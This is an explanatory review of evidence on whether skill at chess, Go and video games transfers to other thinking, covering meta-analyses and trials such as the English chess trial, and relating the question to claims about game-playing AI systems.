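# Does skill at games carry over to other thinking? The human evidence and what it implies for judging AI systems

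## What is far transfer, and how can it be shown?

Transfer of learning is the effect that learning one thing has on how well a person does something else. For example, someone who can drive a car learns to drive a truck more quickly, and mathematics prepares students for physics. Psychologists have studied transfer for more than a century, largely because schools depend on lessons being useful outside the classroom. Games such as chess and Go are convenient for studying transfer because they demand hard thinking and produce clear winners, and because many people believe that the thinking carries over.

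People usually come to that belief by seeing someone win at a demanding game and concluding that the winner is good at strategy in general. *Transfer of Learning* (Perkins and Salomon, 1992) includes a version of it among its first examples: experience at chess might make a person a better strategic thinker in politics or business.

People now make the same inference about AI systems. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego, a board wargame in which players hide the identity of their pieces from each other. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player of all time, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. In *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, Zewe (2026) wrote on a university news site that the system could help decision-makers in military maneuvers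 or business negotiations. Google announced a platform where language models (systems trained on large amounts of text that can attempt almost any task put in words) play games against each other. In the announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the company wrote that games give "a robust signal" of the models' "general problem-solving intelligence".

Sokota and colleagues claim that their method is general. They used the same techniques to build separate programs for a smaller variant of Stratego, the cooperative card game Hanabi and the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*, and they expect the approach to work on problems where someone can build a fast, accurate simulator. This claim is about what engineers can build next, and it leaves open whether the program that beat Niemeijer can do anything else. Jacek Krywk, a journalist quoted in MIT News' *With most information hidden,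 the game Stratego had stumped AI—until now*, pointed out that negotiations, markets and wars usually lack the fixed rules and clear winners of a board game. The Ataraxos team replied that work on any real problem starts with a simplified model of it. That is a fair defense of the method, but a person still has to build the model.

Around 1900 many educators held that Latin disciplined the mind and so helped pupils in every other subject. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested the general idea by experiment. A person practised marking every word on a printed page that contained both *e* and *s*, until he was much faster. Before and after this training he took tests in marking other kinds of words. If practice had strengthened a general power of observation, he should have improved on those tests too. Perkins and Salomon report that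 Thorndike and Woodworth mostly failed to find such gains, and that when Thorndike later compared pupils who had taken Latin with pupils who had not, the Latin pupils did no better in their other subjects. Thorndike concluded that training carries over only as far as two tasks have elements in common.

### Near and far

In near transfer, training on one task improves performance on closely related tasks. In far transfer, training in one domain improves performance in another that is only loosely related to it. In an example from Gobet and Sala's *Cognitive Training* (2022), a student who studies algebra to get better at geometry hopes for near transfer, while one who studies it to get better at Chinese hopes for far transfer. A chess player who takes up a variant with one changed rule is counting on near transfer, while parents who send a child to chess club to raise her mathematics marks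 are counting on far transfer.

Nobody has drawn a sharp line between near and far transfer. Perkins and Salomon say that the two are intuitive notions that "resist precise codification". Gobet and Sala admit that some cases are ambiguous but think most are easy to classify. Their example is the *n*-back task, a memory exercise in which a person watches a stream of items and says whether the current one matches the one *n* steps earlier. If practice at 2-back improved someone's 3-back score, that would be near transfer, while an improvement on an IQ test would be far transfer.

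The cases in between are harder to classify. Suppose people train on 2-back and then improve on a broad test of working memory (the ability to hold information in mind and work with it). On the finer scale that Gobet and Sala mention, a different task that still exercises memory counts as "less near" transfer. In *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*, a review of training for older adults, comprehensive tests of working memory count as far transfer, though the reviewer reports knowing of no official method for deciding. The same result can therefore count as far transfer in one review but not in another, so anyone comparing reviews has to check which tests each one puts in that category.

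Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, tried to replace the single line with nine dimensions. Three concern content: what sort of skill the person learned, what change in performance the researcher looks for, and how much the person has to remember unprompted. The other six concern context:

- the field of knowledge
- the physical place
- the time that has passed
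- the purpose, such as schoolwork or everyday life
- the social setting
- the modality, such as writing or talking

*Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, describes a case that is near on some of these and far on others. A student learns basic genetics in a course and, over the winter break, talks with a relative about the chance that the relative's baby will have brown eyes. The knowledge is nearly the same and the course was recent, but the place, the purpose and the form (a conversation instead of an exam) have changed.

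Under this scheme, how far the benefits of chess lessons transfer depends on where and when they appear. If a child learns chess at school and does better on a mathematics test in the same room a week later, the transfer is far in knowledge but near in place and time. If the lessons help her negotiate a salary twenty years later, the transfer is far on nearly every dimension. Barnett and Ceci concluded that looking for a single effect size for far transfer is misguided.

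### Three claims under one word

People use "transfer" for three claims, and each can be true while the others are false.

The first claim is that training at one thing causes gains at another. For example, a girl takes a year of chess lessons and does better in mathematics than she would have without them. Only this claim is about far transfer as defined above.

The second claim is that a person reuses a skill on a task with the same logical structure. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. A chess player may never have seen this game, but she has often worked back from a checkmate to the moves that force it, and the same procedure works here. A player who leaves four matches wins, because she can take whatever remains after her opponent's move. A player who leaves eight can therefore also win, because she can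 leave four on her next turn. Solving a game by reasoning from its last move to its first is called backward induction. The chess player could use it on the matches without having become any cleverer in general.

This kind of reuse often doesn't happen automatically. Perkins and Salomon describe research on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings of different sizes among three pegs, and on a disguised version in which three monsters pass crystal globes to one another under logically equivalent rules. People who had learned one version usually didn't see its connection to the other or carry their strategies over, but they could apply those strategies once someone pointed out the connection. Perkins and Salomon were unsure whether to call this near or far transfer, because the two puzzles have almost identical structures but look nothing alike.

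The third claim is that a score has predictive value, meaning that an observer can use it to help predict performance on another task, whatever the cause of the link. Sala and Gobet (2017) report in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* that stronger chess players do better on average on tests of cognitive ability, and they think the most likely reason is that able people take up chess and excel at it. If so, an employer may have good reason to hire a chess master for her reasoning, even though chess did not improve it.

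Writers often offer evidence for the third claim, which is predictive, as if it supported the first, which is causal. Someone who reads that chess lessons do not raise intelligence can just as easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that a chess rating does not predict it. Which claim matters depends on the decision. A school deciding whether to teach chess needs evidence for the causal claim. The predictive claim is enough for an evaluator who only wants to know how well a human or machine player will do at some other task.

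### Testing whether training causes gains

A school can test whether chess lessons improve reasoning by random assignment, which means deciding by lot which children get lessons. The groups then differ at the outset only by chance. If the school simply compared the chess club with everyone else, it couldn't tell whether the lessons had helped, because the children who joined might already have been better reasoners. A pretest measures the chance difference between the groups, and a post-test after the lessons shows how much each group has gained.

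Thorndike and Woodworth compared each person's scores before and after training. But people also improve because they have seen the test before, and children improve because they are growing up. A passive control group, which takes both tests and carries on as usual in between, shows how much people would have improved without the training.

Children may try harder on the second test simply because they had a new and exciting lesson from adults who plainly hoped it would make them smarter. To match expectation and novelty, an active control group gets another engaging activity. Gobet and Sala argue that this activity should be demanding, that participants should believe in it, and that it should differ from the training only in the ingredient that is supposed to produce the benefit. For working-memory training, they suggest a visual-search task that gets harder as people improve. They complain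 that researchers often accept much less, and cite a laboratory in Padua whose control participants often filled in questionnaires about their own lives.

Au and colleagues pooled earlier reviews and found no meaningful difference between passive and active control groups. Gobet and Sala respond that this analysis counted some studies more than once, left out everything after 2016, and combined far transfer with near transfer, where they too find little or no placebo effect. The last objection is strong, because combining the two would hide a difference that exists only in far transfer. But Gobet and Sala also report no placebo effect in video-game training, so expectation does not inflate every result. Sala and Gobet's minimum standard is a pretest and both kinds of control group, which lets researchers measure the effect of expectation instead of assuming it.

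### Effect sizes and pooled results

Studies use different tests, so researchers convert their results to a common unit. The effect size is the difference between the trained and untrained groups in standard deviations (SD), written *d* or, with a small correction for sample size, *g*:

effect size = (mean of trained group − mean of control group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

IQ tests have a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, so an effect of 0.3 SD is 4.5 IQ points. It would move an average child from the 50th percentile of the untrained group to about the 62nd. That gain is modest for one child but would be valuable across a whole school.

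An invented example shows how the choice of control group changes this number. Three groups of children start with a mean IQ score of 100. After a year, the passive group averages 102, the active group, which took lessons in another absorbing hobby, averages 105.75, and the chess group averages 106.5. The effect of chess is 4.5 points (0.3 SD) compared with the passive group and 0.75 points (0.05 SD) compared with the active group. Both figures are correct, but only the second separates the effect of chess from the effect of taking an interesting extra lesson.

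A single study of this kind is weak evidence, because with 30 children in each group, the margin of error on a difference of 0.3 SD is roughly half an SD in either direction. The true effect could be zero or very large. Researchers usually deal with this through meta-analysis, which averages the effect sizes of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones, mostly the larger ones. A second-order meta-analysis pools the results of several meta-analyses. Publication bias can still skew the average, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that find none.

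True heterogeneity is the variation among effect sizes that remains after subtracting what chance would produce. Chance alone can produce a lot, as Gobet and Sala show by retelling a demonstration from a textbook by Schmidt and Hunter. A computer drew 30 samples, averaging about 40 people each, from a population with a single true correlation of 0.33. The textbook presented these to readers as 30 studies of the link between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. The correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, and 19 were statistically significant while 11 were not. The link also seemed more reliable in large organizations, but this pattern and the other differences among the studies were due to chance.

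This bears on Barnett and Ceci's objection to a single effect size. If the distance between training and test matters as much as they think, the true effects should differ from study to study, and an average would hide those differences. Gobet and Sala reply that researchers should first measure the true heterogeneity and look for causes only if they find some. This works for the conditions that researchers have studied. But Barnett and Ceci also found that the critical conditions for many key questions were untested, and pooling existing studies can't show what the effects would be under those conditions.

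### Strategic ability as an outcome

Strategic ability, which the observer credits to the winner, is such an outcome for most of this research. It means choosing well when the result depends on what others choose. The right bid in an auction, unlike the answer to an arithmetic problem, depends on the rival bidders, who are trying to work out the same thing about everyone else. Zewe quotes one of the researchers behind Ataraxos as saying that the more a player bluffs, the more the opponent expects it and the less each bluff is worth.

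Most training studies measured skills that don't involve an opponent. For chess and music lessons, Sala and Gobet list mathematics, literacy, memory, general intelligence and similar skills. These studies can still rule out one way that chess might improve strategic thinking. If lessons don't improve general reasoning, they can't make someone a better negotiator by that means. But a player might still pick up the habit of asking how the other side will reply, which could help in a negotiation without raising an intelligence test score. To test for this, researchers have to put players in unfamiliar strategic situations and observe their choices.

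## Does learning chess or Go improve thinking or schoolwork?

Armenia and Poland have made chess lessons compulsory in primary school, and the German city of Bremen decided to give primary pupils an hour a week from 2020 (Islam, Lee and Nicholas, 2019, *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Academic and Non-Cognitive Outcomes*). Supporters mostly hope the lessons will improve pupils' mathematics. Chess involves a little mathematics, in the values of the pieces and the geometry of the board. It also requires concentration, planning and memory, and supporters think that children who practise these at the board will get better at them in class.

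### The pooled studies

Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?*, pooled 24 studies of chess lessons in schools. The studies covered 2,788 pupils who learned chess and 2,433 who did not. The pupils who learned chess were 0.34 standard deviations ahead on average, though the difference varied with the outcome measured, the hours of lessons and where the study was published. The courses whose length is known ran from 10 to 96 hours. Sala (2017) reprinted the analysis, with a list of the studies, in his doctoral thesis, *Once Upon a Time There Was Far Transfer*.

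| Results pooled | Number of effect sizes | Average effect (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.44 |
| Mathematics | 17 | 0.38 | 0.23 to 0.53 |
| Cognitive skills | 16 | 0.33 | 0.13 to 0.53 |
| Reading | 7 | 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.37 |
| Courses of 25 hours or more | 23 | 0.43 | 0.27 to 0.58 |
| Courses under 25 hours | 12 | 0.30 | 0.19 to 0.42 |
| Published in a peer-reviewed journal | 17 | 0.54 | 0.35 to 0.74 |
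| Unpublished | 23 | 0.23 | 0.15 to 0.31 |

Sala and Gobet doubt that chess caused the 0.34 SD gain, mainly because almost none of the studies had an active control group, so enthusiastic instructors and the novelty of the game could explain it. They count only one study that compared chess with another engaging activity, and there the chess group was ahead by just 0.10 SD. They had found a similar pattern with music lessons, where the effect was 0.25 SD against passive control groups and 0.03 SD against active ones.

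The reading result also suggests that something other than chess itself contributed to the gains. Chess and reading have little obvious in common, yet pupils who took chess gained 0.25 SD in reading, about two thirds of their gain in mathematics. One team of researchers suggested that the lessons had given confidence to children with low self-esteem. If so, confidence may also explain part of the gain in mathematics.

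Even taken at face value, an effect of 0.34 SD is unremarkable for a school program. Sala cites a survey of educational research in which the median intervention had an effect of 0.4 SD, so a school that wants better mathematics results has many options that look at least as good as chess, including extra mathematics teaching.

The effect of longer courses is the best argument for chess in these data. The average gain was 0.43 SD for courses of 25 hours or more. Sala and Gobet thought it unlikely that this came only from expectation and novelty, though they couldn't rule that out. But nobody assigned the hours at random, and a school that offers 60 hours of chess may differ from one that offers 10 in its staff, budget or enthusiasm.

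Three years later the figure for chess was much lower. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the chess studies as part of a larger analysis of many kinds of training. This time they required a control group, a pretest, pupils who had not chosen to take the lessons, and a test of ability instead of a questionnaire. They excluded 18 of the 24 studies, added three others and recalculated every effect size. The average effect was 0.13 SD across nine samples (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.27) and 0.05 SD in the three samples with an active control group.

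The lower estimate comes from better studies, but we can't tell from it which flaw inflated the earlier one. In 2016, Sala and Gobet scored each study for random assignment, pretesting and avoidance of self-selection, and results did not differ significantly with the score. The later team changed the set of studies, the outcomes and the calculations together, so we can't separate their effects. The later analysis also had only nine samples, and its data are still compatible with a true effect of a quarter of a standard deviation.

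### Chess against checkers

Sala and Gobet (2017) tried to supply the missing comparison themselves. Their paper *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* describes an experiment with 233 third and fourth graders in eight Italian schools. Three classes had 25 hours of chess lessons from a professional instructor, four had 25 hours of checkers, and four had only their normal lessons. Before and after the lessons, the children answered six mathematics problems from an international survey and filled in a questionnaire about how they monitor their own thinking.

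After adjustment for age and pretest scores, the chess pupils averaged 1.64 correct answers out of six, the checkers pupils 1.75, and the pupils with normal lessons 1.83. Differences this small could easily be chance, and the questionnaire showed no clear difference between the groups either. The pupils with normal lessons played neither game and did just as well, which counts against the idea that chess showed no advantage over checkers only because both games train the same planning.

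The experiment has two weaknesses. The researchers assigned classes by convenience rather than at random, and the test was imprecise, since the average child got fewer than two answers right. Still, the chess group finished slightly behind, so the results showed no sign of a benefit that a more precise test might confirm.

### The English trial

The English trial enrolled 4,009 pupils, nearly as many as all 24 pooled studies combined. Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues (2018) report it in *Does Teaching Children How to Play Cognitively Demanding Games Improve Their Educational Attainment?* The trial took place in 100 state primary schools with many disadvantaged pupils, across 11 local authorities. The researchers planned to group the schools by characteristics such as past mathematics results and the share of pupils who received free meals, then randomly choose which schools in each group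 would get chess.

In a trial funded by the Education Endowment Foundation, 50 schools were to give their Year 5 pupils, aged nine or ten, an hour of chess a week for 30 weeks during normal school time. The other 50 schools carried on as usual. The charity Chess in Schools and Communities supplied the tutors. According to the foundation, the tutors were experienced players, and schools were expected to drop lessons such as music or physical education to make room for chess.

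Jerrim and colleagues found no effect of the chess lessons on mathematics, reading or science. They used the national tests that pupils sit at age 11, a year after the lessons had ended, and compared them with the same pupils' earlier national tests. They had named mathematics as the main outcome in the trial's ISRCTN registry entry, *Does teaching children how to play chess improve maths test performance?* (2013), during the first term of lessons, so the results could not have influenced that choice.

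Chess players objected at once that 30 hours is too little. The grandmaster Ian Rogers made this point in *School Chess Fails PR Test*, though he added that 30 hours in a year is probably the most that many schools would allow. But in the older evidence for chess, about a third of the pooled effect sizes with a known course length came from courses of less than 25 hours, and these too showed an average gain of 0.30 SD. Anyone who cites those studies as proof that chess lessons work can't also argue that 30 hours is too little to have an effect.

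Rogers also questions the teaching. The evaluators noted that some class teachers were concerned about the tutors' classroom skills, and Rogers thinks a country with compulsory training for chess teachers might get a different result. He may be right, but the funder wanted to know what happens under realistic conditions in many schools, and those conditions include uneven teaching.

A better objection concerns the delay before the test. Sala, Foley and Gobet (2017), in *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills*, point out that earlier research had looked for short-term gains. The English researchers did not test mathematics when the lessons ended, so they would have missed a gain that faded within the year. Foley works with the charity that taught the lessons, but that does not make the objection less valid. Even so, it supports only the possibility of a short-lived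 benefit, and parents and schools usually hope for a lasting one.

Sala, Foley and Gobet also suspect a ceiling effect, meaning that the test was too easy for good pupils to show improvement. About half of the children scored above 75% in mathematics. A ceiling could have hidden gains among the strongest pupils, but probably not among the rest, since the average score was 70% with a standard deviation of 20 points. Consistent with this, Rogers reports that disadvantaged pupils as a group did not improve significantly either.

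The passive control group makes this result more convincing, although it would be a flaw in most studies of this kind. Such a group usually makes training look more effective than it is, yet the chess pupils still did no better. The comparison could have hidden a benefit from chess only if the music or sports lessons those pupils gave up had been helping their schoolwork just as much.

Two things limited the trial's ability to detect a small effect. Islam and colleagues note that nearly half of the children already played chess at the start, 48% in the chess schools and 45% in the others, which narrows the contrast between the groups. The trial also randomly assigned whole schools rather than individual children, and because pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other, the result is less precise than a sample of 4,009 suggests. The trial is strong evidence against a lasting gain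 of 0.38 SD, the average in the older mathematics studies, but weaker evidence against a very small gain.

On its *Our impact* page, the charity Chess in Schools and Communities still lists better attainment in mathematics among the effects of its program.

### Bangladesh

Islam and colleagues chose 16 primary schools in rural Bangladesh, where hardly any child knew chess, and drew lots to pick the eight that would get lessons. Before the lessons, only one child could answer three basic questions about the pieces and their moves. A former national champion and a professional coach then gave the fifth graders 24 hours of lessons and about six hours of supervised play, all within three weeks.

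The day after the course, the chess pupils were not significantly better at mathematics. In the national examination nine to ten months later, they were ahead by 0.71 points on a five-point grading scale (p = 0.03). This difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had measured, since measuring more outcomes makes it more likely that some will look significant by chance. They found no effect on creativity or attention.

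The clearest change was in risk-taking. Each child chose among several coin-flip gambles that paid in tokens, which could be exchanged for small goods. The safest option paid five tokens whatever the result, and the riskiest paid 15 for heads and nothing for tails. Right after the course, the two groups made similar choices. Nine to ten months later, the chess pupils risked 1.75 more tokens on average than the other group, and this difference remained statistically significant after the correction.

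The riskiest gamble is worth 7.5 tokens on average, so a child who only wants as many tokens as possible should take it. But a child who prefers five certain tokens isn't making a mistake and may just dislike the risk of getting nothing. The result therefore shows a change in taste or boldness but doesn't establish that the children reasoned better. The gamble also depends on a coin rather than an opponent, so being readier to take it doesn't show that a child has become better at working out what a rival will do.

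The effect may not come from chess itself either. Islam and colleagues suggest that the children got used to competition, which other experiments have linked to lower risk aversion. Any competitive game might do the same, and the study can't test this because its control group was passive. The study also included few schools, and part of the gap arose because the children in the control group seem to have become more cautious between the two tests. It would be worth running a second trial, ideally one that gives the comparison schools a different competitive activity.

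When the researchers returned after nine to ten months, 94% of the chess pupils had played a classmate within the previous week. By then the children had spent far more than 30 hours on the game, perhaps playing hundreds of games each, but they still showed no benefit on tests of attention.

### Other results since the English trial

Several later studies favor chess, and the more promising ones used chess lessons that included mathematics. The conference paper *Can Chess Improve Math Skills?*, presented in April 2026, describes a randomized trial with 42 classrooms in four American schools that serve many low-income families. The chess classes had 32 weekly lessons with explicit links to patterns, geometry and graphing, and the researchers tested those same topics. Both groups improved. The chess classes improved more, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p between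 0.06 and 0.08). Fourth graders did show significant gains in graphing and patterns. The St. Louis Public Radio column *On Chess* mentions a Danish study in which mathematics scores rose after schools replaced one ordinary mathematics lesson with a chess-based one.

These results are respectable for teachers, but they are weak evidence of far transfer. A child who plots squares on a chessboard and then does better at graphing has mostly been practising graphing. To show that the game itself caused the improvement, researchers would have to compare these lessons with equally lively mathematics lessons that use other material.

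Chess in Schools and Communities cites a 2021 Italian study by Meloni and Fanari, *Does chess training affect meta-cognitive process and academic performance?* One group of children had 30 hours of chess and another had 30 hours of sport, and the chess group improved significantly at solving mathematics problems. Sport is as fun and novel as chess, so this design is better than most. But sport takes less mental effort, and few children or teachers expect football to help with mathematics, so expectation could still explain the difference. The result conflicts with the checkers experiment, where the control activity was also a thinking game.

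Two recent studies of younger children add little to the evidence. *Research on the application of chess teaching in the intellectual development of young children* (2025) reports gains in attention, memory, logical thinking and patience. Gains this broad could come from chess, or from any period of keen attention from adults. Yakushina, Chichinina and Dolgikh (2025), in *Chess classes and executive function skills in 5–6 years old children*, compared 44 children in chess classes with 44 others and found that the chess players had better memory for visual and spatial information. They tested the children only once, so the difference may have existed before the classes began.

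### Go

There is much less evidence on Go than on chess, and there appears to be no meta-analysis of Go training alone. The closest is a pooled analysis of 15 studies of board games for older people, including chess, mah-jongg and Go, which the medical news site MDedge reported from a neurology congress. Most of the people studied had cognitive impairment or were at risk of it. They usually played for an hour once or twice a week over three to four months, and their scores improved on two short tests that doctors use to screen for dementia. These results don't show whether Go helps healthy children reason better.

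Sala and Gobet's second experiment in Italy provides the most useful evidence on schoolchildren. They randomly assigned three fourth-grade classes, 52 pupils in all, to 15 hours of chess, 15 hours of Go, or their normal timetable. The same instructor taught both games, so a difference between the chess and Go classes couldn't come from having different teachers. The games replaced hours of mathematics and science. At the end, the class with normal lessons averaged 2.60 out of six on the mathematics problems after adjustment, compared with 2.30 for the chess class and 1.63 for the Go class.

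The Go class did worst, but this doesn't show that Go is harmful. Each condition had only one class, so the effect of the game can't be separated from anything else particular to that class, such as a disruptive pupil or a good regular teacher. The difference between Go and normal lessons was also only statistically marginal after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The safest reading is that 15 hours of either game did not prepare pupils for a mathematics test better than 15 hours of mathematics and science did.

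*A GO intervention program for enhancing elementary school children's cognitive functions and control abilities of emotion and behavior* is a protocol for a Tokyo trial of whether Go improves memory, reasoning and self-control in 35 children aged 8 to 10. Half would get six weekly one-hour lessons with masters from the Japanese Go association, plus short problems at home, and the rest would get nothing. The tests include repeating strings of digits and a standard test of reasoning with patterns. With fewer than 20 children in each group and a passive control group, even a good result would be open to most of the same doubts as the chess studies.

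*The effectiveness of intervention with board games*, a 2019 systematic review, lists much larger effects. In one study, children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) gained 1.18 SD more in digit memory over 16 weeks of Go than the comparison group did. But the comparison group appears to have been children without ADHD who had the same Go training. If so, the figure shows which group gained more from the course, not whether Go works better than another activity. Children who start with low scores also have more room to gain. The review also includes a randomized trial of 147 patients, some of whom played for longer than others. Like the ADHD study, it concerns treatment more than education.

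### Thirty hours and ten thousand

All of the school trials taught beginners, for at most 96 hours. A master may have spent 10,000 hours on the game, some 300 times as long as the 30 hours of lessons that Jerrim and colleagues tested over a year in English schools. Claims that chess gave a grandmaster good judgment therefore concern much longer training than the trials tested.

The existing data can't be extrapolated to thousands of hours of lessons. In the 2016 meta-analysis, each additional hour of lessons was associated with an increase of 0.0038 SD. Over ten thousand hours, that trend would predict a gain of 38 SD, which is absurd. The trend may level off after 50 hours or after 500, and chess may not have caused it.

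Sala and Gobet argue that practice beyond the length of the school trials should add little transfer. Players' knowledge becomes more specialized as they improve, so what they learn late should be less useful elsewhere than what they learned early. Sala and Gobet also consider children the most favorable case, because children's abilities are still developing. On this view, if transfer fails in a ten-year-old beginner, nobody should expect it in an adult expert. The argument is plausible, but it is a prediction from a theory of expertise. Someone who believes chess improves thinking can reply that habits such as checking one's own plan for flaws take years to form, and the school trials don't contradict that.

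Researchers can't randomly assign children to spend ten thousand hours playing chess or Go, so they can only compare people who became strong players with people who did not. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (2025) points out that such a comparison does not show whether chess built the players' ability or the ability made them good at chess.

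## Do video games or any other mental training improve general ability?

Researchers have run dozens of well-controlled trials of video games, often with a comparison group that played a different game, but few of chess. The video-game trials are therefore a better test of whether a demanding game trains abilities that the player can use elsewhere. Some psychologists expect fast action games in particular to do this. According to their "learning to learn" theory, players get better at judging probabilities from the available information, which helps them with other tasks.

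Several teams have pooled these experiments. They disagree about whether games improve thinking and, if so, which abilities benefit.

### The rival reviews

Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet (2018), in *Video Game Training Does Not Enhance Cognitive Ability*, pooled 63 controlled training studies with 3,286 healthy participants who had little or no experience of the game. They included games of any genre except brain-training games and exercise games. Trained participants gained 0.07 SD more than the control groups (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12), which would be about one point on an IQ scale. Corrections for publication bias moved the estimate to between −0.11 and 0.06, depending on the method.

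*Meta-analysis of action video game impact on perceptual, attentional, and cognitive skills* (Bediou et al., 2018) reached a more favorable conclusion about action games, such as shooters. In the training studies it used, researchers took people who played for at most an hour a week and randomly assigned them to play an action game or another game, such as *The Sims* or *Tetris*, for 8 to 50 hours (Neuroscience News, *Action Games Expand the Brain's Cognitive Abilities*). On average, the action group gained 0.34 SD more, mainly in attention and spatial skills.

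*A game-factors approach to cognitive benefits from video-game training* (Smith and Basak, 2023) also used 63 studies, but its search ran to 2021 rather than 2016. It reported a gain of 0.25 SD (0.12 to 0.39) after correcting for publication bias. Attention and perception improved, as did "higher-order cognition" (which includes reasoning, working memory and the control of one's own attention and impulses), but memory for facts and events did not.

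In the most recent review, Zhao and colleagues pooled 133 studies with 14,245 participants and separately analysed surveys, comparisons of gamers with non-gamers, and controlled trials (Petrova, 2026, *Video games might offer a small boost to memory and mental skills*). In the trials, people who played improved slightly more than people who did something else or nothing, and memory was the only specific ability to benefit. Zhao and colleagues call games a potential aid rather than a proven treatment, because much of the evidence is correlational (EMJ, *Video Games Linked to Better Cognitive Ability*).

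| Review | Comparison | Average effect (SD) | Abilities that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet | Any video game against a control group | 0.07, about zero after bias correction | Spatial ability, memory and visual attention, all by less than 0.15 |
| Bediou and colleagues | Action games against other games | 0.34 before bias correction | Attention, spatial skills |
| Smith and Basak | Trained players before and after, with no control group subtracted | 0.25 after bias correction | Attention and perception, higher-order cognition |
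| Zhao and colleagues | Any video game against another activity or none | Small | Memory |

Zhao and colleagues found a benefit only for memory, while Smith and Basak found one for every group of mental abilities they examined except memory. If games reliably strengthened a particular ability, two reviews of the same field should both show a benefit for it.

### Why the reviews disagree

Unlike the other figures, Smith and Basak's 0.25 SD is the trained groups' improvement between the first test and the second, without subtracting the control groups' improvement. Some or all of that gain could therefore come from having seen the tests before. Smith and Basak calculated it this way because many control groups also played video games, and they wanted to study the effects of those games too. They acknowledge that the results are uncontrolled, but they are still more confident that games reliably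 improve cognition than the figure justifies.

Another of their results comes closer to a controlled comparison. People who played games that researchers had picked as the treatment improved about 0.3 SD more on the tests than people who played the control games. Familiarity with the tests can't explain this, since both groups took them twice. Smith and Basak think it's probably because researchers choose control games and tests with a particular difference in mind. Higher expectations in the treatment groups could also have contributed.

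The two 2018 reviews disagree less than it appears from their headline figures. Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet averaged over all games and all abilities, while Bediou and colleagues looked only at action games, and much of their review concerned perception. When Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet compared action games with other games on visual attention tests alone, they also found a gain, of 0.22 SD (0.06 to 0.38).

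The remaining dispute is mostly about how far to correct for unpublished studies. One common correction, called trim-and-fill, assumes that small studies scatter evenly around the true effect. If small studies with high results have no counterparts with low results, the low ones probably went unpublished. The method adds the missing counterparts and recalculates the average. This reduced the estimated gain in visual attention from 0.22 to 0.15 SD, and another method gave estimates between −0.03 and 0.15 SD. Bediou and colleagues estimated that published effects were about 30% larger than those in the full literature. If their figure of 0.34 SD were inflated by that much, the true effect would still be about a quarter of a standard deviation.

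Gobet and Sala trace part of the imbalance to studies by Green and Bavelier, the best-known advocates of action games. They report that these studies found much larger effects than everyone else's because the original papers left out some results and wrongly presented others as coming from separate samples. These problems led to published corrections. Neither side is a neutral judge of this literature, since Green and Bavelier also co-wrote the favorable 2018 review and Gobet and Sala co-wrote the unfavorable one.

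Even if the gain in visual attention is real, it may be closer to near transfer than far transfer. Shooters and many laboratory tests of attention both require people to spot and follow targets in a crowded scene. Oei and Patterson (2015), whose work Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet summarize, trained people on four action games with different mental demands. The players improved only in the abilities their own game exercised.

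The evidence on reasoning matters more for general ability, but it is limited. Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet averaged 31 effect sizes for intelligence and reasoning and found an effect of −0.14 SD (−0.36 to 0.08), or −0.02 without two outliers. Adults under 55 gained 0.16 SD, just short of statistical significance, while older adults apparently lost 0.63 SD. A few weeks of gaming is unlikely to do that much damage, and Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet attribute the loss to a small and inconsistent set of results. The small gain among younger adults calls for the same caution.

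### Gamers and non-gamers

People who already play video games do better on mental tests than people who don't. Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet found a gap of 0.33 SD across 98 studies, which fell to around 0.2 after correction for publication bias. A later update of the favorable review put the gap between action players and non-players at 0.64 SD. Both gaps are well above the 0.07 SD from the training experiments. Either mentally quick people are more likely to take up games, or years of play produce gains that a few weeks of training cannot.

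Two results count against the second explanation, that years of play build up general ability. If it were true, the people who play most should score best, but among players the correlation between weekly hours and mental ability was only 0.03. People report their hours inaccurately, which would make any real link look weaker, but a strong link would still produce a correlation well above 0.03. The length of training also didn't matter in the experiments. Bediou and colleagues reasonably call for more studies with over 30 hours of training, because the existing experiments can't rule out a benefit that takes hundreds of hours to appear.

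The advantage players do have is also narrow. In studies that measured both speed and accuracy, players were 0.46 SD faster but only 0.05 SD more accurate.

### Strategy games

Strategy games are the genre most relevant to strategic ability. In *Rise of Nations*, for example, the player develops a civilization while competing with rival civilizations in real time. Basak, Boot, Voss and Kramer tested the game on older adults in 2008. According to Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet, the players improved at switching between tasks, rotating shapes in the mind and holding information in working memory. But in 2016, Minear and colleagues studied a real-time strategy game and found no effect on working memory, short-term memory, spatial ability or reasoning.

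We can't conclude much from two trials with opposite results, especially as one tested older people. Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet grouped *Rise of Nations* with the games that researchers compared with no gaming at all. In such comparisons, games other than action games had an average effect of 0.13 SD, which novelty and expectation might explain.

The case for strategy games often rests on what they demand of players, but those demands show only which skills good players need while playing. *Health Benefits of Video Games in Adolescents and Young Adults*, a 2026 review, suggests that strategy games may hone mental flexibility, working memory and sustained attention. It notes that *StarCraft*, a war game set in space, requires players to adapt to changing situations, manage resources and make large-scale decisions. Chess also demands planning and concentration, but the English pupils who learned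 it did no better at school.

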